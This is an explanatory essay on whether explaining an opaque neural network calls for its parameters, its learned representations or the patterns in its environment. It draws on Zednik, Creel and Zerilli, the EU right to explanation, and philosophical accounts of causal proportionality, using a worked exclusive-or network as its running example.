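# Whether explaining an opaque AI system requires its parameters or the patterns it represents

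## What is opaque about a system whose every parameter is known?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns numbers into other numbers. It might turn the pixels of a photograph into a score for "cat", or the details of a loan application into an estimate of risk. Its developers choose the general form of the calculation, but an automatic procedure, called training, sets most of the values in it, sometimes billions of them. Training runs the program on examples and corrects it. Anyone who has a copy of the finished network can print out every value, yet often cannot tell why the network gave a particular answer. Engineers and philosophers therefore call these systems opaque, or black boxes. A field of research called explainable AI tries to address this problem.

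It seems strange to call a system opaque when all its parameters are known. One reaction is that the explanation lies in the parameters, but there are too many of them to get through. Another is that a good explanation would instead cite the patterns a network forms internally from its input, or the regularities in the world that its behaviour follows. The philosopher Carlos Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, set these options side by side and argued that opacity is something other than ignorance of the parameters.

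### A network small enough to read

A neural network consists of small computing units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and one further number, the bias, and passes the sum, z, through a simple non-linear function (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024, *Neural Networks*). A very common function is max(0, z), which returns z if it is positive and zero otherwise. The function's output is the unit's activation. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. They are fixed after training, whereas the network computes its activations afresh for every input. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units.

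Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, work through an example with two hidden units that anyone can follow by hand. It takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

The network has nine parameters: four weights of 1 from the inputs to the hidden units, hidden biases of 0 and −1, output weights of 1 and −2, and an output bias of 0. There are only four possible inputs.

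| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, for instance, h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, so the output is 2 − 2·1 = 0. A model without the hidden units could not get every row right, because its single fixed weight on x2 would have to raise the output when x1 is 0 and lower it when x1 is 1. It minimizes average squared error by answering 0.5 every time.

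Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville wrote these weights down and checked that they work. Training by gradient descent would have started from small random values, then repeatedly measured the error on the four examples and adjusted every parameter slightly to reduce it. They warn that this would usually not find whole numbers as clean as these. It could also find a different solution that works just as well. For example, tripling the two weights leading into h1 and dividing the weight leading out of it by three leaves the network's output the same for every input.

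One correct description of what this system does is the list of its nine parameters and the formula that uses them. Together they determine the output for any input, including inputs nobody had considered. For example, the system returns 1 when the inputs are 0.5 and 0.5.

Another correct but much shorter reply is that it computes exclusive-or, the logical operation whose result is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. That description also fits other networks. For example, a network with hidden units max(0, x1 − x2) and max(0, x2 − x1), whose output is their sum, gets all four rows right by a different calculation, and returns 0 when both inputs are 0.5. The parameters also determine the output for inputs other than 0 and 1, which "exclusive-or" leaves unspecified. This omission is a defect only if the network will receive such inputs.

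The remaining reply depends on where the training examples came from. Suppose they came from a staircase with a switch at the top, another at the bottom, and a lamp that is lit exactly when one switch is up and the other is down. Then the network tracks a lamp controlled by two switches. This description refers to a lamp and switches, which are not in the file. If training on records of whether two referees disagreed had produced the same nine numbers, the first two descriptions would still be true, but the one about the lamp would be false. In the rest of this discussion, "environmental pattern" means a regularity of this sort, either in the training data or in the world where people use the system.

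In the table, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same pair of hidden activations, (1, 0). These activations carry the information that exactly one switch is up, but not which one, and the output depends on that information. Jurafsky and Martin describe the hidden layer as forming a representation of the input. Here, a representation is a state or pattern of activations that carries information about something and that the system uses because it carries that information. None of the nine parameters is the representation of "exactly one switch is up". Changing the bias of −1 to 0 removes the pattern (both hidden units now give 1, and the output is −1), but it would be odd to conclude that the bias by itself meant anything about switches.

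### Humphreys's definition

Most philosophers start from the definition of opacity in Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, which is about scientific simulation and does not discuss neural networks. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at time t exactly when X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". It is *essentially* opaque to X when X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

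On this definition, a system is opaque relative to someone. The lamp network is opaque to a child who cannot multiply and transparent to most readers of the table above. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, describes this relativity at two levels. Individuals differ in what they know and in what they want from a system, and whole populations, such as humans, differ from others in how much information they can process. Essential opacity belongs to the second level. Zednik adds that the impossibility is practical rather than logical. It comes from limited time, money and computing power, so better tools of analysis can reduce it.

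The word "all" makes the definition strict, since a single missing element is enough for opacity. Whether a system is opaque therefore depends largely on which elements are relevant. Humphreys leaves that open, noting in a footnote that it depends on the kind of process. One mathematician may treat a step in a proof as part of what justifies the theorem, while another finds it too trivial to mention.

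Humphreys also seems to have two different problems in mind. The first is that simulations run so fast, and through so many steps, that no group of people could reproduce them. The second appears in a remark he borrows from the physicist Steven Weinberg. If a computer followed every molecule in a glass of water, the result would be "a mountain of computer tape", and it is unclear how anyone would find the water's turbulence or temperature in it. More time would help with the first problem, but it is much less clear that it would help with the second, because someone with centuries to read the tape would still need to know what in it counts as temperature.

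Zednik fills the gap in the definition. He treats an element as something like a step in turning input into output, and it is epistemically relevant if the agent can cite it to explain another element or the system's output. He also writes that a relevant element is one the agent already knows. Taken literally, that would make opacity impossible, since nobody could fail to know a relevant element, so the sensible reading is that the agent could cite it if he or she knew it. He deliberately leaves "explain" loosely defined. The agent might cite the magnetisation of some hardware in a physical explanation, a string of binary digits in a mathematical one, and the goal that string represents in a rational one.

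### Having the numbers and still asking

Zednik argues against defining a network's opacity as its developers' ignorance of its parameters, for two main reasons. First, developers typically have the parameter values, and they are often the first to ask for an explanation anyway, to show that a system does what it should or to repair it when it does not. Second, many deep networks (those with many layers of units) form high-level representations of abstract properties of their training environment, and these do not map neatly onto individual parameters. In those cases, he thinks, knowing the representations is arguably far more useful for explaining behaviour than knowing the weights of single connections. He grants that the definition is tempting, because developers do not pick the values, and the values interact in non-linear ways that make their joint effect very hard to predict.

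The argument from developers shows only that a list of parameter values is not yet an explanation, which hardly anyone would dispute. An explanation might still need to cite nothing besides the values, since the developers might only lack the time to work out what the values jointly imply. The case for citing something else depends more on the argument from representations, which rests on findings about particular networks.

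Creel argues in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that more time would not be enough to make a system transparent. Humphreys had suggested in an earlier book that a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down until a person could, in principle, examine each step. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton proposed a more practical test, that a person should be able to take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. The lamp network passes Lipton's test easily. Creel replies that a person can, in a bare sense, trace any program, but that tracing a large one could take longer than a human life. Even a successful trace covers only one route from one input to one output, so following an easy path that ends in an error message does not make the whole program transparent.

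Creel divides transparency into three kinds. *Functional* transparency is knowing which algorithm a system carries out, meaning the high-level rules by which it turns inputs into outputs. *Structural* transparency is knowing how the code realises that algorithm. Cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey found coding errors in two standard software packages for the same model only by comparing the packages' results. *Run* transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, on particular hardware with particular data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and reading the code would not reveal this.

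She argues that a system can have any one of these without the others, as neural networks show. Given the weights and an image, one could follow the computation through thousands of units and predict the classification. It would still be unclear why the network succeeds or how much each unit contributed, so functional transparency would be missing even though every step is known. In the lamp network this gap is small and easy to overlook, because someone can fill in the four rows and recognise exclusive-or. But recognising the function is a further step after the arithmetic, and the table for a network with a million inputs would be far too long for anyone to recognise the function that way.

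*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) summarizes a different distinction, drawn by the philosopher Florian Boge, between opacity about *how* a deep network learns and opacity about *what* it learns. Greif describes the first kind a little differently, as a lack of insight into how the model operates, so "how" in this literature can mean either how the network was trained or how the trained network works. Someone can know what a network does without knowing how it learned, or the reverse. The reader of the lamp network's table knows what the network does with its inputs but nothing about how training might have produced its weights, because it was never trained. An engineer could have a log of every adjustment made during training, and the final weights too, without noticing that they implement exclusive-or or that the data came from a staircase.

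Humphreys's later work moved in this direction. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, reports that Humphreys came to speak of the "representational opacity" of deep networks. The phrase covers both ignorance of how a network builds its model of the data and a difficulty with the representations themselves, which are implicit and distributed. A representation is implicit if a person can identify what it represents only through further inference or transformation, and distributed if it is spread over many units. Both descriptions fit Weinberg's tape rather well.

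The puzzle about parameters remains even when experts have full access to a system. It is therefore separate from the opacity that arises because companies and governments withhold how their systems work, or because many people lack the training to read code.

### The three candidate answers

Zednik holds that many kinds of explanation are equally legitimate and that their usefulness depends on who is asking. He develops this view by sorting requests for explanation into four questions. His pluralism does not settle a harder disagreement about whether talk of representations and environments is only a convenient shorthand for facts about parameters, or describes something that an account in terms of parameters would miss.

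Lipton and Humphreys, in his earlier work, come closest to defending the answer "parameters", since they take transparency to mean being able to follow the calculation step by step. Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording indirectly support it, because they doubt that a large trained network must have a compact description that could replace the parameters. Zednik defends "representations" for deep networks whose learned patterns do not line up with single weights. He also defends "the environment" for people whose questions are about objects, colours, persons or intentions.

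## Does the right explanation depend on who is asking?

Zednik thinks it does, because people with different jobs ask different questions about the same system. He takes his list of questions from David Marr, a vision scientist who proposed in 1982 that researchers should study information-processing systems at three levels. At the computational level, they ask *what* the system does and *why*. At the algorithmic level, they ask *how* it does it, and at the implementational level, they ask *where* in the brain or hardware this happens. Marr applied these levels to machines as well as brains, and one of his examples was a supermarket cash register.

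### What, why, how and where

An answer to a what-question describes the function f that maps each of the system's input states to an output state. For the lamp network, the four-row table does this.

A why-question is about the world outside the system. Following the philosopher Oron Shagrir, Zednik writes f′ for the regularity between the things that the input and output states represent. In the staircase example, f′ is the regularity that the wiring lights the lamp when exactly one switch is up. Showing that f corresponds to f′ answers the why-question. The network returns 1 for (0, 1) because those inputs represent one switch down and one up, the output 1 represents a lit lamp, and the wiring lights the lamp when the switches are in those positions.

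A how-question is about the intermediate states between input and output and the steps that lead from each to the next. In the lamp network, these are the activations h1 and h2 and the arithmetic that produces and uses them. A where-question is about which physical parts carry those states, such as a particular region of a chip.

Zednik's main example is a system that estimates the risk of lending to someone, which he borrows from the computer scientist Richard Tomsett and his colleagues. Training fits the system to records of earlier applicants' incomes, ages, home addresses, and whether they repaid on time. Bank staff then enter a new applicant's details and receive a risk score. The what-question is which score results from each combination of values in the fields INCOME, D.O.B. and HOME_ADDRESS. The why-question is about people's actual incomes and debts. Suppose low earners in the old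 records missed payments three times as often as high earners, and the system gives low earners correspondingly higher scores. Then f matches f′, and "people on low incomes repay less reliably" is a reasonable answer to why this applicant got a high score.

Zednik allows f′ to hold either in the environment where the system learned or in the one where people now use it, and the two can differ. If low earners begin to repay as reliably as everyone else, f stays the same, because the parameters are fixed after training. The old correlation between income and repayment still explains how the system came to give its scores, but it no longer justifies them. Someone who asks "why" may therefore want to know the origin of a behaviour or its justification, and an applicant who contests a refusal mostly wants the justification.

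### The people around the loan system

| Person | Question | What the explanation should cite |
|---|---|---|
| Teller who enters the data (operator) | What? | The input and output fields and their formats |
| Employee who decides on the loan (executor) | Why? | The level of financial risk that the score stands for |
| Applicant (decision-subject) | Why? | The facts about the applicant that led to the outcome, such as a low income |
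| Auditor or regulator (examiner) | Why, and sometimes how | The regularities the system has learned, such as a link between foreign birth and risk |
| Developer (creator) | How, and sometimes where | The learned categories between input and output, and the hardware |

The teller needs to know little about the system, such as that the date of birth is entered as YYYYMMDD rather than DDMMYYYY. The employee who makes the decision has to know that a score of 0.794 means a fairly high risk, but can do the job without knowing how the system reached that score.

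Zednik argues that for the employee, the applicant and often the auditor, transparency means "looking out" at the environment in which the system learned and now operates, although the phrase "black box" suggests explaining a system by opening it up. An applicant wants to hear about income and debts, and would learn little from a description of hidden units.

Zednik mostly assigns auditors why-questions, but in his conclusion they ask how-questions too, and the loan example suggests a reason. Place of birth is not one of the three fields named above, so a system with only those fields could discriminate against people born abroad only through a proxy for birthplace, such as home address. An auditor could discover the disparity by comparing scores for applicants born at home and abroad. To find out whether the address is responsible, the auditor would also have to vary the inputs one at a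 time or examine the system's states between input and output.

Zednik gives examples in which where-questions matter, though they look least relevant to ordinary users. After a fatal crash, investigators may need to recover data from the hardware of a self-driving car that no longer runs. A loan applicant may care which country a cloud service stores personal data in, because laws differ between countries.

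### Why developers seldom need single parameters

Zednik thinks that even developers, who seem most likely to need the parameter values because they have to repair the system, rarely gain much from citing them one at a time. They often can't know in advance whether changing a single parameter will transform the system's behaviour or make no noticeable difference. He compares this with cognitive science, where researchers usually explain a mental process by describing steps in a calculation and only rarely by describing how individual neurons interact.

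He imagines that training has given the loan system categories roughly like character traits, such as "honest", "persevering" or "foolhardy". A bank employee might see nothing unusual about someone who once lost money in a Ponzi scheme, while the system combines several facts about that person, classifies the person as "foolhardy" and returns a high risk score. A developer who wanted to stop this would do better to find the category and its effect on the score than to try out changes to individual weights.

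These categories are hypothetical, and Zednik does not claim that any real loan system has them. His argument is also about *single* parameters, so it does not rule out an explanation that cites many parameters acting together. The developer who has found the troublesome category will probably still have to change some weights to remove it. But the example makes it plausible that someone can know every weight and still not know which ones to change.

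### Tanks and clouds

Zednik illustrates why-questions with a well-known story that he calls probably apocryphal. A neural network learns to tell photographs of enemy tanks from photographs of friendly ones, but only because the friendly tanks were all photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud. The answer to the what-question, that the network classifies the pictures correctly, is reassuring until one asks the why-question and learns that the network relies on the weather rather than the tanks. An officer deciding whether to fire would want to know this, and so would a war-crimes investigator afterwards. Since the story may never have happened, it is not evidence about real networks, which would have to come from experiments on how training data shape behaviour.

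It also makes "looking out" harder than it sounds. In those photographs, the network's outputs match the tanks' allegiance and the weather equally well, so studying the photographs alone wouldn't reveal which one the network tracks. One way to find out is to show it an enemy tank in sunshine. Another, which Zednik suggests, is to use a *heatmap*, an image that highlights the pixels most responsible for a classification. For the tank network, it would probably highlight the clouds.

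Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for making heatmaps, works backward through the network from the output, one layer at a time. At each step it uses the activations and connection weights to calculate how much each unit contributed to the activity in the next layer, until it reaches the pixels. The resulting explanation cites the weather, which is outside the network, but the evidence for it comes from inside, partly from the parameters. Zednik's claim about looking outside the network is therefore much more convincing as a claim about what an explanation has to cite than about what someone has to examine to establish it.

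Zednik acknowledges that people can use a heatmap to answer a why-question only if they recognise something in the highlighted pixels. Machine learning, however, is good at finding regularities that nobody has a name for. He suggests that in such cases people may have to trust experts who understand the system mathematically, as a court relies on an expert witness.

### What European law requires

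In 2019, when Zednik was writing, lawyers disagreed about whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Zednik thought the GDPR might entitle applicants to know which factors counted, but not how the system calculated the outcome. He found that sensible because the personal data belong to the applicant, while the data structures and processes belong to the company.

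The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has since decided a case that closely resembles his example. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit insufficient. According to the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch, Dun & Bradstreet had told the customer little more than that it gave equal weight to certain socio-demographic data. An Austrian court found that this fell short of the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the GDPR requires, and the court that had to enforce this finding asked the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to provide.

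The judgment of 27 February 2025 (case C-203/22) requires the company to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which personal data it used and how. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that merely handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. Nor is "the detailed description of all the steps in automated decision-making", according to the judgment as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Lipton's test for transparency was whether a person could step through every calculation, but the Court treats a full list of the steps as inadequate for helping the person understand how their data was used. It adds that the company must still give an explanation when the system is complicated.

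The Court suggests, as one example, that it might be adequate to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A bank might say that the applicant would have got the loan with another €300 a month in income. This explanation does not fit neatly into Zednik's scheme. It mentions income, as an answer to a why-question would, but does not claim that low earners default more often. It describes only how the output depends on the input, and anyone able to rerun the system with a different income could produce it. The Court also went somewhat further than Zednik expected, since the customer is entitled to know *how* the company used the data, though not at an engineer's level of detail.

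Under the ruling, a company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. So a regulator might properly receive a formula that the customer never gets. All this supports Zednik's view that a good explanation for one person can be useless to another. But the Court was asking what people need to contest a decision, and its legal answer does not settle what makes an explanation true or complete.

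Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. Under the current text, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, the right applies when an organisation relies on an AI system's output to make a decision that significantly affects someone, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most of the categories of system that the Act lists as high-risk, but only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article does not mention parameters or algorithms. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer federation, argues that such an explanation should enable people to notice that someone has violated their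 rights.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the Act's timetable, the Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026, with no exception for the chapter containing Article 86. However, the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, postpones the rules for classifying and regulating the listed high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

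### Reasons of the kind people give

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, the philosopher John Zerilli (2022) defends explanations that may leave out a system's inner workings altogether. He distinguishes three qualities one might want in an explanation. A complete explanation lays out all the workings, a realistic one is faithful to how the system computes its predictions, and an interpretable one is one that the person subject to the decision can understand. He thinks that for the most complex networks, an interpretable explanation will usually not be complete and sometimes will not even be realistic.

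He argues that this is often acceptable when the purpose is to judge whether a decision was justified. An explanation can then be good enough if it presents the decision as the result of something like beliefs and desires and tracks how the system behaves.

People already explain one another's decisions by giving reasons. They might say that a judge gave a lenient sentence because she believed the offender was remorseful and wanted to rehabilitate him, and nobody expects an account of her neurons. Zerilli classes both human beings and image-recognition networks as systems whose inner operations are too complex to follow. If reasons are enough to assess a judge's decision, it seems odd to demand much more from a machine.

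The theory behind this comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three strategies for predicting what something will do. The first uses physics, which always works in principle but is usually impractical. The second relies on the thing's design, as when someone consults a diagram of a chainsaw's moving parts. The third, the *intentional stance*, treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. This works well for a chess computer. Someone who assumes that it "wants" to win and "knows" the rules can rank the 20 or 30 legal moves from best to worst and expect it to play one of the top few. The same assumptions help in judging a move already made, because they supply the goal it was meant to serve.

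Zerilli limits his claim to explanations that justify decisions. He does not extend it to repairing or controlling a system, and he accepts that some cases call for a deeper explanation. So he and Zednik could agree that the applicant needs reasons and the developer needs a different kind of explanation.

Zerilli also describes a distinction of Marr's that is awkward for Zednik. In 1977, five years before he set out the three levels in full, Marr separated phenomena that can be analyzed systematically from those that depend on a great many processes at once, "whose interaction is its own simplest description". The levels were a method for the first kind, and Zerilli places deep networks in the second. If that is right, a how-question about such a network may have no answer much shorter than a full description of the network, and a developer looking for a "foolhardy" category may not find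 one. Researchers who faced this difficulty with the networks of the 1980s resorted to whatever methods gave them some understanding, such as damaging part of a network to see what happened or grouping similar patterns of activation. Whether a particular network contains compact categories is an empirical question that can't be settled in advance using Marr's levels.

### Can a useful explanation be false?

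Zerilli is replying to critics including the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. As he presents their view, an explanation that ordinary people can understand should rest on a fuller one that is faithful to how the system computes its predictions. Many explanations offered by explainable AI lack this support, which these critics consider a defect.

An explanation can satisfy its audience and still be false. Suppose one loan system bases its scores on income and another uses home address, which happens to be a proxy for being born abroad. Suppose also that the bank's current applicants who were born abroad have low incomes, so the two systems agree on every applicant's score. "Your income was too low" is short and easy to understand, and it attributes a sensible aim to the bank, but it is false for the second system. An applicant who gets a raise and reapplies to that system will be refused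 again, and an auditor who accepts the explanation will miss the discrimination.

Zednik's account supports a good reply, though he does not spell it out. On his account, a person's role determines which question to ask, but the answer still has to be correct. An answer to a why-question is correct only if f corresponds to the regularity the answer cites, and f covers applicants the bank has not yet seen. The second system would give a high score to a well-paid person from the wrong district, so its f does not correspond to a regularity about income. Zednik also warns that techniques that replace a complicated f with a much simpler formula, which holds approximately for a limited range of inputs, always risk oversimplifying or misrepresenting the system.

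Zerilli can answer in a similar way, because he requires an explanation to track the system's behaviour, even if it doesn't match the inner computation. The story about income predicts that the applicant will succeed after a raise. That prediction fails, so the story does not meet his standard.

This seems right for two systems that give the same output for every possible input. No applicant could fare better under one than under the other, so someone contesting a decision would seem to have little reason to care how the systems differ inside. But nobody can try every possible input on a real system. An explanation that fits ten thousand tested applicants may fail for the next one, and knowing the inner steps is one of the few ways to predict where it will fail. Applicants therefore also have some reason to want an explanation that is faithful to those steps, as evidence that it will keep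 holding, and researchers have developed tests for faithfulness. Developers need faithfulness more directly because they will be changing the inner steps. The Court's requirement that companies describe the procedure they *actually* applied also tends to support Rudin's position, because a company could not meet it with plausible reasons that played no part in the decision.

However, knowing who is asking does not always settle which explanation is better. Two developers who ask the same how-question about a system could receive different correct answers, one that goes through all the weights and another that names a few learned categories. Zednik would usually recommend the categories because developers can do more with them. The shorter answer is easier to use, but whether it also explains the behaviour better depends on what a good explanation may leave out.

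## Does leaving out detail make an explanation better?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam thought that leaving out detail often makes an explanation better, and he used the example of a square peg with one-inch sides that does not go through a round hole one inch across. In principle, someone could describe the position of every molecule in the peg and the board and calculate from the laws of physics that the peg gets stuck. Putnam thought this calculation would explain little, if anything. A much better explanation is that the peg and the board are rigid and the peg is too wide. It measures √2 inches, or about 1.41, from corner to corner, which is more than the width of the hole. A steel peg of the same size would get stuck for the same reason, although its molecules are quite different.

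This explanation leaves out the molecules, but it cannot leave out much else. Bradley (2020), in *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, shortens it to the statement that the peg is square. That statement alone is not enough, because a square peg with half-inch sides is only about 0.71 inches from corner to corner and would go through the hole.

Most philosophers of science now roughly agree with Putnam. In the introduction to *Levels of Explanation*, Robertson and Wilson (2024) say the orthodox view is that the best explanations need not come from fundamental physics, although some of the book's contributors doubt that talk of levels is useful at all. Robertson and Wilson also warn that a less detailed description is not automatically an explanation. Dropping decimal places from a measurement can teach us nothing. Similarly, rounding all of a network's weights to two decimal places would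 shorten the description of the network without explaining its behaviour.

Philosophers made these arguments about pegs, pigeons and gases, so applying them to a network's weights extends what they argued. But if a network's weights are roughly like a peg's molecules, then a printout of the weights is the wrong place to look for an explanation.

### A pigeon that pecks at red

Stephen Yablo gave the idea a more exact form in 1992. Suppose a pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. It seems better to say that she pecked because the target was red than because it was scarlet, since she would have pecked at a crimson one too. Yablo called red the more *proportional* cause.

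He defines a proportional cause as one that passes two tests. The first is for excess detail: if a more general property had been present without this one, the effect would not have happened. Being scarlet fails this test, because a target that was red but not scarlet would still have made Sophie peck. The second is for missing detail: if the property had been present without some more specific version of it, the effect would still have happened. Being red passes both tests, but being coloured fails the second, because Sophie ignores coloured targets that are not red.

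According to *Proportionality* (2021), a philosophy blog post, Yablo went further, holding that in this case the claim about red is true and the claim about scarlet is false. That is hard to accept, since replacing the scarlet target with a blue one would have stopped the pecking. It is easier to defend the weaker view that both claims are true, but that someone who hears only about scarlet does not learn whether Sophie would peck at a crimson target.

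Under Yablo's first test, a network's exact weights are too specific a cause of its answer if other weights would have produced the same answer. We can check whether this is true of the lamp network.

### When a detail stops mattering

The most useful test comes from James Woodward, who thinks of causes in terms of *interventions*, or idealised experimental manipulations. One variable causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. Explaining an outcome means showing how it would have differed under such interventions.

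Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, uses this idea to define when someone may leave detail out. Let E be whatever needs explaining, let L be a very large set of detailed variables, and let U be a much smaller set of higher-level variables. L is irrelevant to E *conditional on* U if all of the following hold:

- Some interventions on the L variables change E.
- Some interventions on the U variables change E.
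- Once interventions have fixed the values of U, further interventions on L that are compatible with those values do not change E.

The standard example is a gas in a container. Describing it molecule by molecule takes six numbers for each molecule (three for position and three for momentum), or more than 10²⁴ in all. These details matter to the pressure, because speeding up all the molecules would raise it. But at a given temperature and volume, changing the molecules' positions and momenta makes practically no difference to the pressure, except in arrangements so rare that their probability is zero. So an explanation of the pressure can include the temperature and volume and leave out the molecular details.

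Whether a detail is irrelevant in this sense depends on E. The macroscopic variables that explain a gas's pressure do not explain its specific heat, the energy needed to warm it by a given amount. Explaining that requires quantum mechanics. Conditional irrelevance can also be approximate, or hold only under the conditions that usually occur. *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?* (Robertson, 2021) builds on this to argue that the independence of one science from another comes in degrees. Atoms would not be stable if matter obeyed classical physics, so quantum mechanics matters a great deal to biology. Yet its discovery did not revolutionise biology, because most of the quantum detail makes no difference once the biological facts are given.

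Woodward claims less for this argument than Putnam claimed for the peg. He holds that people *may* leave out conditionally irrelevant details without losing anything, not that a detailed explanation would be worse if someone could produce it, which often nobody can. Richard Feynman helped create the quantum theory of electrons, but he said in the 1950s that he did not understand why some metals lose all electrical resistance at low temperatures. Equations he knew very well presumably implied the answer, yet he had no explanation until other physicists worked out what the effect depended on. Developers who have every parameter of a network and still ask why it behaves as it does seem to be in a similar position.

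### Changing the weights without changing the answers

The lamp network computes h1 = max(0, x1 + x2), h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) and y = h1 − 2·h2. Its answers survive a rescaling of the weights around h1, and a little algebra shows why. If someone doubles both weights leading into h1 and halves the weight leading out of it, the unit computes

h1′ = max(0, 2·x1 + 2·x2) = 2·max(0, x1 + x2) = 2·h1

and the output is

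y′ = ½·h1′ − 2·h2 = ½·(2·h1) − 2·h2 = h1 − 2·h2 = y.

| x1 | x2 | h1 before | h1 after | h2 | y before | y after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The algebra never assumes that the inputs are 0 or 1, so the outputs agree for every possible pair of numbers. It works because doubling z doubles max(0, z), and any positive factor would do in place of 2. (The bias of h1 is 0. If it were not, it would need doubling as well.)

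Together, the three weight changes leave every output the same, but the weights are not unconditionally irrelevant. Halving only the outgoing weight of h1 would lower the output for (0, 1) from 1 to 0.5. The outputs stay the same because each incoming weight of h1 multiplied by the outgoing weight is still 1 (1·1 before the change and 2·½ after it). In general, what a hidden unit of this kind adds to the output depends only on the size of its outgoing weight times each incoming weight and times the bias, and on whether the outgoing weight is positive or negative. Once those products and that sign are fixed, the individual weights make no further difference. This is conditional irrelevance in Woodward's sense, with the products and the sign as U and the weights as L.

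The rescaling result is real but small. Four parameters belong to h1, and the argument replaces them with three products and a sign. A unit with a thousand inputs and one outgoing connection has 1,002 parameters, and the argument removes one of them. The products also aren't what most people mean by the patterns a network represents. Rescaling therefore shows that individual weight values can be the wrong thing to cite, but it hardly shows that weights in general are.

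If only the four outputs in the table need explaining, many more changes make no difference. For instance, setting both weights into h2 to 2 and its bias to −3 leaves all four rows unchanged. It changes the output for (0.9, 0.9) from 0.2 to 0.6, but no pair of switches produces that input.

The individual weights matter again if E is the effect of a repair. Suppose a developer adds 0.1 to the outgoing weight of h1 in both versions of the network. For the input (0, 1), the original now returns 1.1·1 = 1.1, and the rescaled version returns 0.6·2 = 1.2. So two networks that give identical answers can respond differently to the same adjustment, and further training would change them in different ways. An explanation that leaves out individual weights may explain a network's answers well enough but still mislead someone who is about to edit it.

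### Removing whatever makes no difference

Michael Strevens also wants explanations to contain only what makes a difference, but he identifies it by removing everything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* covers three accounts: his, Woodward's and the one based on mechanisms. To find what made a difference to an event, Strevens starts with a set of true statements that *causally entails* it, according to *Depth*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. This means, roughly, that one can derive the event from the statements and that the steps of the derivation follow a real causal process. He then removes every statement the derivation doesn't need and makes the rest as general as he can while the derivation still works.

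The lamp network's answer to (0, 1) shows how much detail an explanation can leave out. The two weights on x1 are multiplied by zero, so they don't affect the answer. The outgoing weight of h2, −2, doesn't affect it either, because h2 is also zero. For h2 to be zero, the weight from x2 to h2 and the bias of h2 only have to add up to zero or less. The remaining four parameters only have to combine to give 1. The explanation therefore needs one inequality and one equation instead of nine exact values.

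For the input (1, 1), by contrast, both inputs and both hidden units are above zero, so changing any one of the nine parameters by itself would change the output. Strevens could still replace the nine values with a more general condition on how they combine, but he could not drop any parameter. So even a tiny network may have no single list of "the weights that matter", because the list varies with the input.

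Tests of this kind may discard the actual cause. Billy's stone shatters a bottle that Suzy's stone would otherwise have shattered a moment later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* raises the worry that one could delete Billy's throw, keep Suzy's, and still derive that the bottle shatters. Requiring the derivation to follow the real causal process is supposed to prevent this. A network with a spare unit that would take over if another failed would pose the same problem. Removing the working unit would leave the output unchanged, but it would be wrong to conclude that the unit had done nothing.

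### Why very different systems behave alike

Robert Batterman and Collin Rice (2014) examine behaviour that many different systems share, such as the large-scale flow of fluids. A simple computer model, in which particles hop between the points of a grid and collide according to a few fixed rules, reproduces this flow. Real molecules do not live on a grid, so the model does not describe the mechanism of any actual fluid. Batterman and Rice argue that this *minimal model* nevertheless explains the flow when combined with a demonstration that most of the details that distinguish fluids from one another and from the model do not affect how they flow.

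Physicists call a group of such systems a universality class. *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* defines this as a set of systems that behave similarly despite possibly drastic physical differences. The paper argues that modellers often try to find a minimal model within the class rather than a mechanism its members share.

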